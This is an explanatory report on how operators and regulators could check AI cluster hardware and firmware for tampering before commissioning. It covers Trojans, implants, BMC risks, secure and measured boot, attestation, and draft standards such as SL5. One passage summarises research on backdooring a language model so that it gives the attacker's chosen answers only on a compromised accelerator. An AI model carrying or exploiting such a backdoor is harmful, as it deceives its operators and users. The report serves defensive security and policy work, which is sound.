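# Checking AI Cluster Hardware and Firmware for Tampering Before It Goes Into Service

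## What could be altered in an AI cluster, and at what stage

An AI cluster is a group of servers, equipped with specialised chips and a fast network, that works as one computer to train or run AI models. Chip designers, foundries, memory makers, assembly plants and freight firms in several countries each handle part of it, and any of them could alter a component before the operator takes delivery. So could an outsider who infiltrates one of these firms or intercepts a shipment. Commissioning is the installation, testing and acceptance of a cluster before it holds valuable models or data. A government that licenses cluster operators could require them to look for tampering during commissioning. The choice of checks depends on what someone could have altered and who had the opportunity.

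### The parts of a cluster

The relevant parts are those that run code or carry data. The table lists them for one GB300 NVL72, a recent rack design. The counts come from NVIDIA's configuration guide *Appendix B* and from Lenovo, which sells its own version of the rack.

| Part | What it does | Number in one rack |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (here GPUs) | Most of the computation in training and running models | 72 |
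| Host processors | Run the operating system and pass work to the accelerators | 36 |
| Memory | Holds model weights and data during computation | Beside every processor |
| Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) | Remote control of each server | One host BMC in each of 18 compute trays; the switch trays have their own |
| Network cards | Carry data between servers, and to storage | 72 for accelerator traffic, 18 for storage and management |
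| Internal switches | Link the 72 accelerators into one unit | 9 trays |
| Storage drives | Hold the operating system and cached data | 162 |
| Power shelves | Supply the trays with power | 6 or 8 |
| Liquid cooling | Carries heat away from the chips | Cold plates, a manifold and a coolant distribution unit |

There are more switches outside the racks, along with many optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light for fibre cables. For a cluster of eight racks and 576 accelerators, the counts in NVIDIA's guide add up to 71 Ethernet switches and about 3,500 transceivers, or roughly six transceivers per accelerator.

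Most of these parts contain firmware, which is software stored in a device that runs before and beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's update instructions for the GB300 rack list ten separate firmware files, covering the compute trays, the network cards, four layers of the switch trays, the power supplies and the power-shelf controllers. NVIDIA's equivalent guide for the smaller DGX B200 also covers the storage drives and the small chips that route and clean up signals inside the server. It treats NVIDIA and Intel network cards separately, so even one server runs firmware from more than one company.

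The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board, is the most powerful of the minor parts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) describes it as a trusted component that operates apart from the operating system and allows remote control even when the machine is off. Operators of large GPU clusters depend on BMCs because restarting thousands of servers by hand is impractical. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, an administrator can use a BMC to change a server's start-up settings, install new firmware and control what the server boots.

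The US National Security Agency, NSA (2023), warned that an attacker who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could switch off other security features, manipulate data on attached drives and spread implants across a network. Wiping the server and reinstalling the operating system may not help, because the BMC sits beneath it, as InfoQ noted in *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026).

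### One server's route to the rack

The accelerator in a GB300 server starts as a set of design files at NVIDIA. Other chip designers share this work with outside firms. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Broadcom is Google's partner on its TPU chips, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's Trainium. Design teams also buy ready-made circuit blocks from specialist suppliers. An engineer at any of these companies could add malicious logic to the files, and every chip that a foundry made from them would carry it. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), a survey, rates early insertion as the cheapest for the attacker and the widest in reach. However, colleagues work on the same files and may notice the change.

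NVIDIA has no chip factories of its own, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries. Foundry staff have the chip's complete layout and the masks, the stencils that print it onto silicon. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) considered a rogue insider at this stage who changes a finished layout before production, and carried the attack through to a working chip. A customer has little to compare such a chip with, because if the foundry is suspect, so is every chip it makes, and no clean specimen exists. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) takes this problem as its starting point.

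Next, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into dies and mounts them with stacks of memory on a common base. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reported that, as of July 2026, TSMC made some of the dies for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in Arizona and sent all of those dies about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging. The memory stacks came from South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. Packaging and test workers could fit a substitute die or memory stack, or divert goods. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) points out that foundries, assembly plants and test houses that hold the original design can produce more units than the customer ordered and sell the surplus.

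Contract manufacturers then solder the packaged chips onto boards, along with the BMC, flash memory for firmware, and hundreds of cheap components that nobody outside the factory examines one by one. NVIDIA's annual report names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its products. At this stage, a line worker or parts buyer could add or swap a component, and whoever programs the flash chips could load altered firmware. Some of this work has moved to the United States. Wistron's new plant in Fort Worth, Texas, will make tens of thousands of boards a month, according to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*, but TrendForce's *Wistron Produces First U.S.-Made GB300 Baseboard* puts the plant at just 5% of NVIDIA's output.

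System integrators combine boards, drives, network cards, cables and power supplies into trays and racks. Far more people handle the hardware at this stage. For Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300, NVIDIA says more than a million rack components come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites. Integrators routinely install and update firmware, so an unauthorised version would not seem unusual.

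Carriers, customs officers, resellers and warehouse staff handle the finished racks. They cannot change a circuit inside a chip, but they may have a whole machine to themselves for hours or days. Intercepting a shipment to alter the equipment before it reaches the buyer is called interdiction. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide for the US standards agency NIST (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022), lists it as a supply-chain threat, along with companies that pose as legitimate suppliers. An attacker can instead replace a device with a lookalike in transit or storage, which *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) calls less demanding and equally effective. Installers and the vendor's technicians then work on the machines in the data centre.

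### Five kinds of compromise

An attacker who targets an AI cluster usually wants the model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to develop it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that theft by a rival state could erase years of technological advantage, and that a thief can tamper with the many safeguards against misuse that are built into the weights. An attacker might instead want to change a model's behaviour without the owner noticing, or to damage the cluster.

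A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture. It usually lies dormant until a rare condition triggers it, so ordinary testing misses it. Researchers have shown that Trojans can serve each of the three aims, though on hardware quite different from a data-centre GPU. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, leaked the weights of four models from a wireless device by hiding them in its normal transmissions. A server has no such radio link to a bystander, so a Trojan there would need another way to send data out, most plausibly through the network.

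*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent change, a backdoor split between an edited language model and a compromised accelerator. The model behaved normally on trusted hardware and gave the attacker's chosen answers only on the altered chip. The attacker in this scenario supplies custom chips for small devices and receives the customer's weights to fit them to the chip. A seller of standard GPUs does not receive the weights, so the attack is harder to carry over to a large cluster. Sabotage requires less of the attacker. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes how a malicious foundry or design supplier could make an AI chip that passes its factory tests, then wears out early and produces errors.

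An implant is hardware or firmware that someone adds to a finished device to gain covert access or control. On a board, it might be an extra chip on the lines between the BMC and its flash memory, where it could change code as the BMC loads it. The attacker needs physical access and some knowledge of the board, but not a foundry. What the attacker gains depends on where the implant sits. An implant beside a BMC could give control of the server, while one on a network card could copy the traffic. An implant leaves physical evidence, at least in principle, because the board no longer matches its drawings.

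Anyone who can write to a device's flash memory can alter its firmware without adding hardware, whether at the factory, in a warehouse or through a corrupted update. Altered firmware in a BMC or network card can give an attacker a way to steal model weights, and in a power controller it could shut down a rack. It is also the easiest compromise to copy across thousands of machines.

A counterfeit or substituted part differs from what the buyer ordered. It may be a used chip sold as new, a lower-grade part with a false label, or an unrecorded surplus unit. The motive is usually money, and the harm is usually early failure, but a counterfeit can also do worse harm by carrying malware. In a worked example by Diamond and colleagues, a company unknowingly buys servers with counterfeit components. The machines run 25% slower than the old ones and contact unfamiliar addresses abroad, and an investigation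 finds malware inside.

The last kind is a flaw that a genuine part has when it leaves the factory and that an attacker later exploits. Because nobody has tampered with the part, it will pass every test of authenticity. Even a small flaw can do great damage to a model. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed that flipping a single bit in GPU memory could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

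### Hashes, signatures and two ways of starting a machine

Firmware is data, so cryptography offers good ways to detect changes to it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length number. SHA-256, which the GB300's compute trays support, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing the hashes of two copies of a firmware image is therefore enough to tell whether the copies match.

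A hash alone does not show where a file came from, so the maker adds a digital signature, computed from the file's hash and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature is no evidence that the code is harmless, because an attacker who steals the private key, or inserts code into the maker's build before signing, can produce a malicious file with a valid signature.

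Secure boot checks signatures when a machine starts. The root of trust, the hardware component that all other checks on the device depend on, verifies the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece then verifies the next, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is missing or wrong, the start-up halts.

Measured boot keeps a record and blocks nothing. Before each piece of code runs, the piece before it computes its hash, called a measurement, and sends this to a protected register, often in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The register does not store a simple list. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, each step computes

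new value = H(old value ‖ measurement of the next piece)

The register's final value therefore depends on every piece and on their order. Malicious code that runs late in the sequence can add to the register but cannot restore an earlier value without restarting the machine. The operator compares the final value with reference values, the measurements that a genuine, unmodified device should produce. Secure boot accepts an old, flawed version of the firmware if the maker signed it and has not revoked it. Measured boot also runs the old version, but it records which version ran.

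Both methods examine code rather than circuits, and a Trojan in a chip leaves the firmware hashes unchanged. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes on-chip monitors against another type of attack, also treats firmware and chip tampering separately. It leaves compromised firmware to measured and verified boot, and acknowledges that a Trojan introduced during design or fabrication could bypass any monitor on the same chip.

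### Why check before commissioning

Before commissioning, a cluster holds nothing worth stealing. If the operator finds a suspect server at that stage, they only have to replace a part and accept some delay. Once the model weights have arrived, the operator must also find out what has leaked, and an implant with network access may have spread to other machines or removed its traces. Machines are also far easier to take apart while no customer or training run depends on them. Measurements taken before commissioning give a baseline for every later check, including checks on replacement parts.

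Commercial pressure works in the other direction. In the example from Diamond and colleagues, managers push the IT staff to install the new servers quickly, working nights and weekends with help from the reseller's technicians, and the company discovers the malware only after deployment. AI clusters are built under similar pressure. NVIDIA estimates that deployment at a prepared site could take as little as 14 days, according to EconoTimes' *Foxconn Puts Factory Integration at Center of AI Infrastructure Push* (2026). Foxconn will also build containers of AI hardware in Houston and test them before they leave the factory, with deliveries from early 2027, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026). An operator who receives a complete container has less reason to open it, so some checks may have to move to the factory.

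There are four broad approaches to the problem. The first is attestation, in which each device provides a signed report of its identity and measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes it as a way for a chip to prove to third parties that it is, for example, a real NVIDIA chip with the latest security updates. The second is to buy only from suppliers and factories that the operator or the government has vetted. The third is to guard shipments in transit and physically inspect what arrives. The fourth is to accept that some compromised parts will get through and design the cluster so that no single part can do much harm.

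## What laws and draft standards already ask operators to check

As of December 2026, binding law contains very little on any of these four approaches. Most laws on advanced AI regulate the companies that develop models and leave the choice of hardware checks to them. The detailed checks are in voluntary standards. The main proposals in the US Congress are also about models.

### What is binding

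California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publicly describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or alteration. A developer could include hardware checks in that description, but the law does not require any.

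The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give adequate cybersecurity protection to the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's NIS2 directive requires data-centre and cloud companies to manage security risks from their direct suppliers. Neither law specifies how an operator should examine a server on arrival.

US federal reviews of new models began as a voluntary scheme. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order to establish them. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which took effect in December 2025, is more relevant to hardware. It directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires. The framework must cover supply-chain threats, including counterfeit parts, as well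 as tampering, theft and insiders.

Section 1513 applies to companies only through their contracts with the department. The department must write the framework into its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, which supply the clauses for defence contracts. A company that develops or hosts AI for the department would then have to comply or lose the work, but contractors have no duty under section 1513 until the clauses exist. The framework would not cover a cluster that serves only commercial customers. The act required a progress report to Congress by June 2026, but it is unclear whether the department has finished the framework.

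None of these laws requires an operator to get a licence before switching on an AI cluster. The nearest US precedent is an export control scheme that the Commerce Department created in 2024. It lets foreign data centres get advance approval to import controlled American chips, after a review that includes the data centre's security. The scheme is meant to prevent chips from being diverted or misused, so the department examines the buyer rather than the condition of the hardware.

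### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious current proposals on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three, on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two committees. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no duty to check hardware or its supply chain. The closest provision in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a large developer's safety framework to cover cybersecurity that protects nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

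Regulators could still require hardware checks. Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which would have to address the security of weights. The Under Secretary could reasonably decide that weights are not secure on unexamined machines. Developers would also have to explain how they incorporate widely accepted practices, which could include existing supply-chain standards. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

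Even so, the duty would fall on the model developer, who may not own the cluster. The July text covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the framework duty applies to those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A cloud company that rents out clusters but trains no such model would be exempt, even though its staff receive the servers. The developer would have to pass any hardware duty on to the cloud company by contract.

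Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. That would leave a regulator less room to add hardware checks.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime for AI models, requiring developers to get approval before releasing one. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency but doesn't mention hardware. Hashim and colleagues mention no hardware supply-chain duty in either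 proposal, though their comparison is short and could have missed a minor clause.

The SAFE draft would let the government limit the inputs to model development, which could include computing power. Such a limit would restrict how much hardware a developer uses but wouldn't address whether anyone has altered it. Most of the draft's measures would also start only after 18 months, and operators will have put many new clusters into service by then.

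### From RAND's security levels to the SL5 draft

The most detailed list of hardware checks for AI clusters is in a voluntary draft standard named after Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. In that report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop, from amateurs at Level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. They treated supply-chain attacks as one of several routes to the weights, alongside stolen passwords, break-ins and bribed staff, so a company could not reach the higher levels with network security alone. They also judged that SL5 was out of reach at the time and would probably need government help.

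*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top security level, SL5, into requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. The standard is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but no company has to follow the draft.

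The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A control is a numbered requirement, and many have blanks for the user to fill, such as which components to inspect and how often in the control on inspection. An overlay fills some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the same method as a stopgap until there is a data-centre standard specifically for AI.

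Six controls matter most when an operator buys and receives hardware:

| Control | What the operator would do | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SA-4, acquisition | Write security features into accelerator contracts, with provision for tests before acceptance | How strong each feature must be |
| SR-5(2), assessment | Test a sample of accelerators before acceptance | Sample size, method of selection, failures allowed |
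| SR-9, tamper protection | Use accelerators that resist or detect physical attack | Which mechanisms, and against which attacks |
| SR-10, inspection | Inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards | Which parts, how many, how often, and what counts as a failure |
| SR-11, authenticity | Keep out counterfeits, using lists of approved bidders and manufacturers | Which lists, and who must receive reports of counterfeits |
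| SR-3(3), subcontractors | Have contractors put the same duties into their subcontracts | Which suppliers are relevant, and how to confirm that they comply |

SA-4 applies earliest. It lists six features for the contract: a root of trust with an identity built into the hardware, memory that the host processor cannot read, encrypted links between accelerators, checks that only authorised code runs, attestation, and tamper protection. The designer has to include these before tapeout, when the design goes to the foundry, because a buyer cannot add them to a finished chip. The operator therefore needs to negotiate years before delivery.

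Few operators have that much influence over a chip designer, and current products do not fully meet SL5. It would have the accelerator itself control memory isolation and code verification, but Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips both depend on a protected area of the host processor. They also point out that vendors do not claim their commercial designs can withstand physical attack. The draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. If a government made all six features a condition of a licence today, there might be no product on sale that qualified.

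SR-5(2) calls for evidence that the features work. The operator tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid cryptographic proofs, and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would expose a disabled protection or a crude substitute, but not a hardware Trojan that leaves all three functions intact. The SL5 guidance for this control covers only accelerators, so an operator could follow it fully without testing any baseboard management controllers or network cards.

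SR-9 deals with physical attacks on accelerators that handle protected weights. Encryption cannot protect data while the chip computes with it, so physical protection has to extend beyond the root of trust to the compute cores and memory. For example, a device might erase its secrets when it detects an attempt to open it. A companion control, SR-9(1), extends anti-tamper measures to design and manufacture. The operator doesn't control those stages, so it would have to rely on the chip company's evidence.

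SR-10 covers physical inspection, such as radiography (X-ray imaging), material analysis and electrical testing. NIST's text allows inspection at random, at set intervals or in response to warning signs, such as a change of packaging, factory or seller. The draft does not specify which parts to examine or what counts as a suspicious result. One operator could therefore comply by X-raying a single board, and another by taking apart a server from every delivery.

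The other two controls concern suppliers. For SR-11, Thiergart and colleagues suggest lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, and note that the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components if the government cooperates. SR-3(3) extends the operator's requirements to subcontractors and adds due diligence on fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. This matters when a rack's parts come from dozens of factories and the operator has a contract only with the integrator. Each company must still enforce the requirements on its own suppliers for them to work.

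Other parts of the draft do give numbers. Thiergart and colleagues require new background checks every 13 months for staff in the most sensitive positions, and shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels across a stated range of frequencies. For the hardware supply chain, they mostly refer readers to another NIST document.

### What NIST SP 800-161 adds

SP 800-161 Revision 1 is NIST's guide to managing cybersecurity risk in supply chains. NIST published it in 2022 and updated it in 2024. Its main audience is federal agencies, and private companies have to follow it only where a law or contract requires it.

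The guide explains how to apply controls from SP 800-53 to suppliers. It divides the work among the staff who buy and run individual systems, the managers of each business activity, and senior managers, who set the policy and decide how much risk to accept. It also provides templates for a supply-chain strategy, a plan for each system and a risk assessment of each supplier. For many controls, it advises organisations to require their main contractors to apply the same controls and pass the requirement on to subcontractors.

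It also adds its own controls, and the SL5 draft adopts one of them, SR-13, which requires an inventory of direct suppliers. For each supplier, the operator records the contract, the products, the systems that use them and how critical they are. An inspector could use this inventory to decide which of a cluster's thousands of parts to examine first. It would be less useful for tracing a substituted component on a circuit board, because it covers only companies that sell directly to the operator.

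SP 800-161 advises organisations to examine critical components for signs of tampering before use and periodically afterwards. The SL5 draft repeats this advice and adds examples of techniques. Because SP 800-161 is written for organisations of every kind, it does not give a sample size for accelerators or a list of faults to look for on a GPU board. SR-13 also leaves a blank for how often to update the inventory. An operator who follows the SL5 draft's reference to SP 800-161 will find a sound management process but will still have to choose numbers such as the sample size and the update interval.

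Other voluntary guidance also emphasises management. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the NSA and its partners advise organisations to assess vendors, monitor them over time and put security requirements and audit rights into contracts. They also recommend bills of materials, which are lists of components, for AI systems and software. Audit rights would help an operator see a supplier's test records. A bill of materials gives the operator a list to check a delivery against, but someone still has to do the check.

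### Turning one control into a licence condition

A licence condition must be more exact than a voluntary standard, because an operator that fails it could lose the right to run a cluster. SR-5(2) would be a good basis for a licence condition, since each of its three functions has an outcome an assessor can observe. The details below illustrate how a regulator could fill the gaps, and none of them comes from an existing rule.

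The regulator would first define a pass for each function:

- **Attestation:** The assessor sends the accelerator a new random number. The accelerator must return that number with its measurements, under a signature that traces back to the maker's certificate. The measurements must match the maker's reference values for an approved firmware version.
- **Firmware verification:** The assessor tries to install three faulty firmware files: one without a signature, one signed with the wrong key, and a genuine file with one bit changed. The accelerator must refuse all three and report its original measurements after a restart.
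- **Memory isolation:** The assessor places a known pattern in the accelerator's protected memory, then tries to read it from the host with full administrator rights. The attempt must recover no part of the pattern.

The assessor would run the tests in the configuration the operator plans to use. This is important for Blackwell because its memory isolation depends on the host processor, so a test with one processor and set of security settings would prove little about a cluster that uses different ones.

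The regulator must also fix the sample size. Suppose a delivery contains N accelerators, of which D have a fault that the tests would always reveal. If the assessor picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty unit is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the eight-rack cluster of 576 accelerators described earlier, a 95% chance of detection would require these samples:

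| Faulty accelerators among 576 | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 58 (about 10%) | 28 |
| 6 (about 1%) | 226 |
| 1 | 548 |

A small sample is therefore enough to find a problem that affects a whole batch, such as altered firmware loaded at the factory. It is almost useless against an attacker who modifies one chosen machine, because a sample of 28 has only about a 5% chance of including that machine. Attestation runs over the network without anyone opening a server, so the regulator could require it for all 576 accelerators and use samples for the other two tests. If any unit in the sample failed, the operator would have to hold the delivery and test every unit.

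The operator would file the serial numbers of all delivered accelerators, a list of those sampled, the firmware versions, the host settings and the signed test logs. It would also file a record of any failed tests and what it did about them. The regulator could then repeat the tests on a few of the same units and compare the results.

An operator under pressure to open on time should not choose which units are checked. NIST's text for SR-5(2) allows either the organisation's staff or an independent body to do the assessment. A licence could require an independent assessor, who would pick serial numbers at random after delivery so that no supplier could prepare the selected units in advance. The FRONTIER Act's July text offers a model for independence, under which a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The assessor would still depend on the hardware's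 manufacturers for correct reference values.

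## The case for making every device prove its identity and firmware

Of the four approaches, only attestation can examine every accelerator in a cluster without anyone opening a server. Once the software is set up, checking 576 GPUs takes little more work than checking one, and the operator can repeat the check every day. Supporters would therefore make attestation the core of a licence and use slower methods, such as X-rays and supplier audits, for whatever it misses.

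*Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023) points out that cloud companies cannot depend on purchase contracts alone to know that their equipment is secure. A network card, for example, can itself report whether it still has the firmware that its maker installed, which an operator cannot learn from a contract. The specification was published by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, and its contributors came from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Intel and other companies that buy or make this hardware.

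The cost per device is low because many makers already build the necessary hardware into their products. The operator mainly needs software to collect and check the reports, and common standards reduce that work. For example, *Redfish SPDM Attestation* (Sun, 2023) proposed a single attestation interface for OpenBMC, open-source firmware for baseboard management controllers (BMCs), so that an operator could query different makers' devices in the same way.

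Checking every unit also avoids sampling, which could easily miss a single altered machine. Palmer and colleagues allow for attestation during provisioning, at first deployment, periodically in service and at redeployment, so the same system can check replacement parts and firmware updates.

The best argument for attestation is that it makes undetected tampering much harder. Without it, someone with access to a warehouse might only need to rewrite a flash chip. If every device must attest, that attacker also needs the maker's signing key, access to the maker's build system, or a way to defeat the device's root of trust.

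### One exchange, step by step

In the exchange, a device reports on itself to a verifier, which is software run by the operator or an assessor. Most devices in an AI server use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard set of messages for this purpose. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists the commands that its network devices support, including those for requesting certificates and measurements.

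Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the process for the H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. Attestation on this GPU is part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the administrators of the machine. The process works as follows:

1. The verifier requests the device's certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The H100 has a chain of five, from its attestation key and device identity key up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
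2. The verifier replaces the root certificate it received with its own trusted copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a fake. It checks each signature in the chain and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce, and requests the measurements.
4. The GPU returns a report with 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and firmware. It signs the report with its attestation key.
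5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the report contains the nonce it sent.
6. The verifier downloads the reference values for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signature on them and compares them with the measurements. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. An attacker might record a valid report from a server, alter the server's firmware and later send the recorded report. The signature would still be genuine, but it would cover an old nonce, so the verifier would reject the report. With a 256-bit nonce, the chance that an old nonce matches the new one is negligible.

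This protection depends on who chooses the nonce. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes an interface for its switch trays in which the nonce is optional, and the tray's BMC generates one if the user leaves it out. A compromised BMC could then resend an old report with its old nonce. A licence should therefore require the verifier to supply the nonce every time.

The final verdict covers more than firmware hashes. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results for a GPU, including whether secure boot is on and whether debug facilities are off. Engineers use debug facilities to look inside a chip, so an assessor would want them disabled before the cluster handles valuable weights.

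### How a device gets its key

The exchange is only as trustworthy as the device's private key. Palmer and colleagues describe how a device can start with a unique random secret in protected storage. Either the chip generates the secret or the manufacturer's provisioning facility injects it. A secret generated inside the chip never has to leave it, but a thief at the facility might copy an injected one.

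The device derives its identity key from this secret. The facility's certificate authority, which keeps its private key in a secure device, signs a certificate for the matching public key. The device can use its identity key to certify a separate attestation key, which it uses to sign the routine reports.

Palmer and colleagues recommend designing this process on the assumption that the factory is hostile and attackers fully control its networks. They also recommend auditing how many certificates are signed and how many chips are made and scrapped. If a factory has issued more certificates than it can match to chips, someone may have created identities for counterfeits.

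Many devices also tie their keys to their firmware with a method called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). With H for a hash function and F for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, each stage of the start-up receives a new secret:

secret₁ = F(device secret, H(first firmware))

secret₂ = F(secret₁, H(next firmware))

Permanent code in the chip calculates secret₁ and then blocks access to the original device secret until the next restart. The first firmware receives only secret₁, and it passes only secret₂ to the next stage. Each stage's keys come from its secret. If an attacker changes the firmware, its hash changes, which changes the secret and the keys, so the altered firmware cannot sign with the genuine version's key.

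NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors and operating system, works in a similar way. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates. The top three come with the card's firmware image, and NVIDIA adds the fourth to write-once memory during production. The card creates the other two each time it starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other a hash of the firmware that runs in normal use. The card signs its measurements with the last certificate's key. If someone replaces the running firmware, the earlier stage will put the replacement's hash in the certificate, where the verifier can see it.

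### Where the reference values come from

Makers publish reference values in signed files called reference manifests. NVIDIA offers three attestation services: one verifies reports remotely, one supplies manifests and one shows which certificates have been revoked. An operator can also run NVIDIA's verification software locally or use another company's verifier, such as Intel's, which supports attestation of NVIDIA GPUs.

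Manifest contents vary by device. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* shows that the manifest for a ConnectX-7 network card has a version number and a hash for each of four levels of firmware. This manifest covers only measurements that affect security. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* marks which of a newer card's measurements are in its manifest.

Some measurements lack a reference value partly for practical reasons. A serial number, for example, differs on every device, so no single value could match it. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value, so a pass doesn't cover everything the device measured. A regulator should ask for a list of the measurements left out.

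The manifests can also be inconvenient to use. An April 2025 review on the wiki of the IETF, the main internet standards body, found that NVIDIA's service had manifests for GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches. Only the ConnectX-7 file used a newer standard format, and it lacked a product identifier, so software could not sort its values by product. Its signing certificate was valid for 15 years. These details inconvenience whoever writes the verifier but are not evidence of insecurity. Still, an operator with several suppliers may have to write special code for each one.

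A more serious problem arises when an operator doesn't use the maker's values at all. NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* describes an open-source tool that helps cloud operators bring servers into service, and lists among the tool's principles that the machine is untrustworthy. Yet according to NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation*, the tool's check of a server's start-up relies on "trust on first use". It assumes that a new machine is clean, records its first measurements and uses them as reference values from then on.

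Comparing later reports with the values the tool first recorded is a reasonable way to notice whether one customer altered a server before the next customer uses it. It doesn't help in commissioning, because the tool would record firmware altered before delivery as correct. The operator can also set the tool to approve every report automatically, though NVIDIA advises caution with this setting. A licence should require reference values signed by the maker for the first check and forbid automatic approval.

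### Which parts of a GB200 rack can attest

The GB200 is the predecessor of the GB300 and has a similar rack design. NVIDIA (2025) lists its main parts as compute trays, switch trays for NVLink (the fast connection between the GPUs), power shelves and Ethernet switches. The table combines information from NVIDIA's documents on the different devices.

| Part | Method | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|
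| GPUs | SPDM, as part of confidential computing | Firmware, driver and security settings |
| ConnectX-7 network cards | SPDM | Four levels of firmware |
| BlueField-3 network cards | SPDM | The card's processors, network functions and its own BMC |
| Switch-tray BMC | SPDM, through a separate security chip | BMC firmware |
| Switch-tray FPGA, a reprogrammable control chip | SPDM, through a separate security chip | The chip's configuration file |
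| NVLink switch chips | SPDM, through separate security chips | Switch firmware |
| Switch-tray host processor | SPDM and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Start-up firmware and some settings |
| Compute-tray BMC and host processors | Confirm with NVIDIA | Confirm with NVIDIA |
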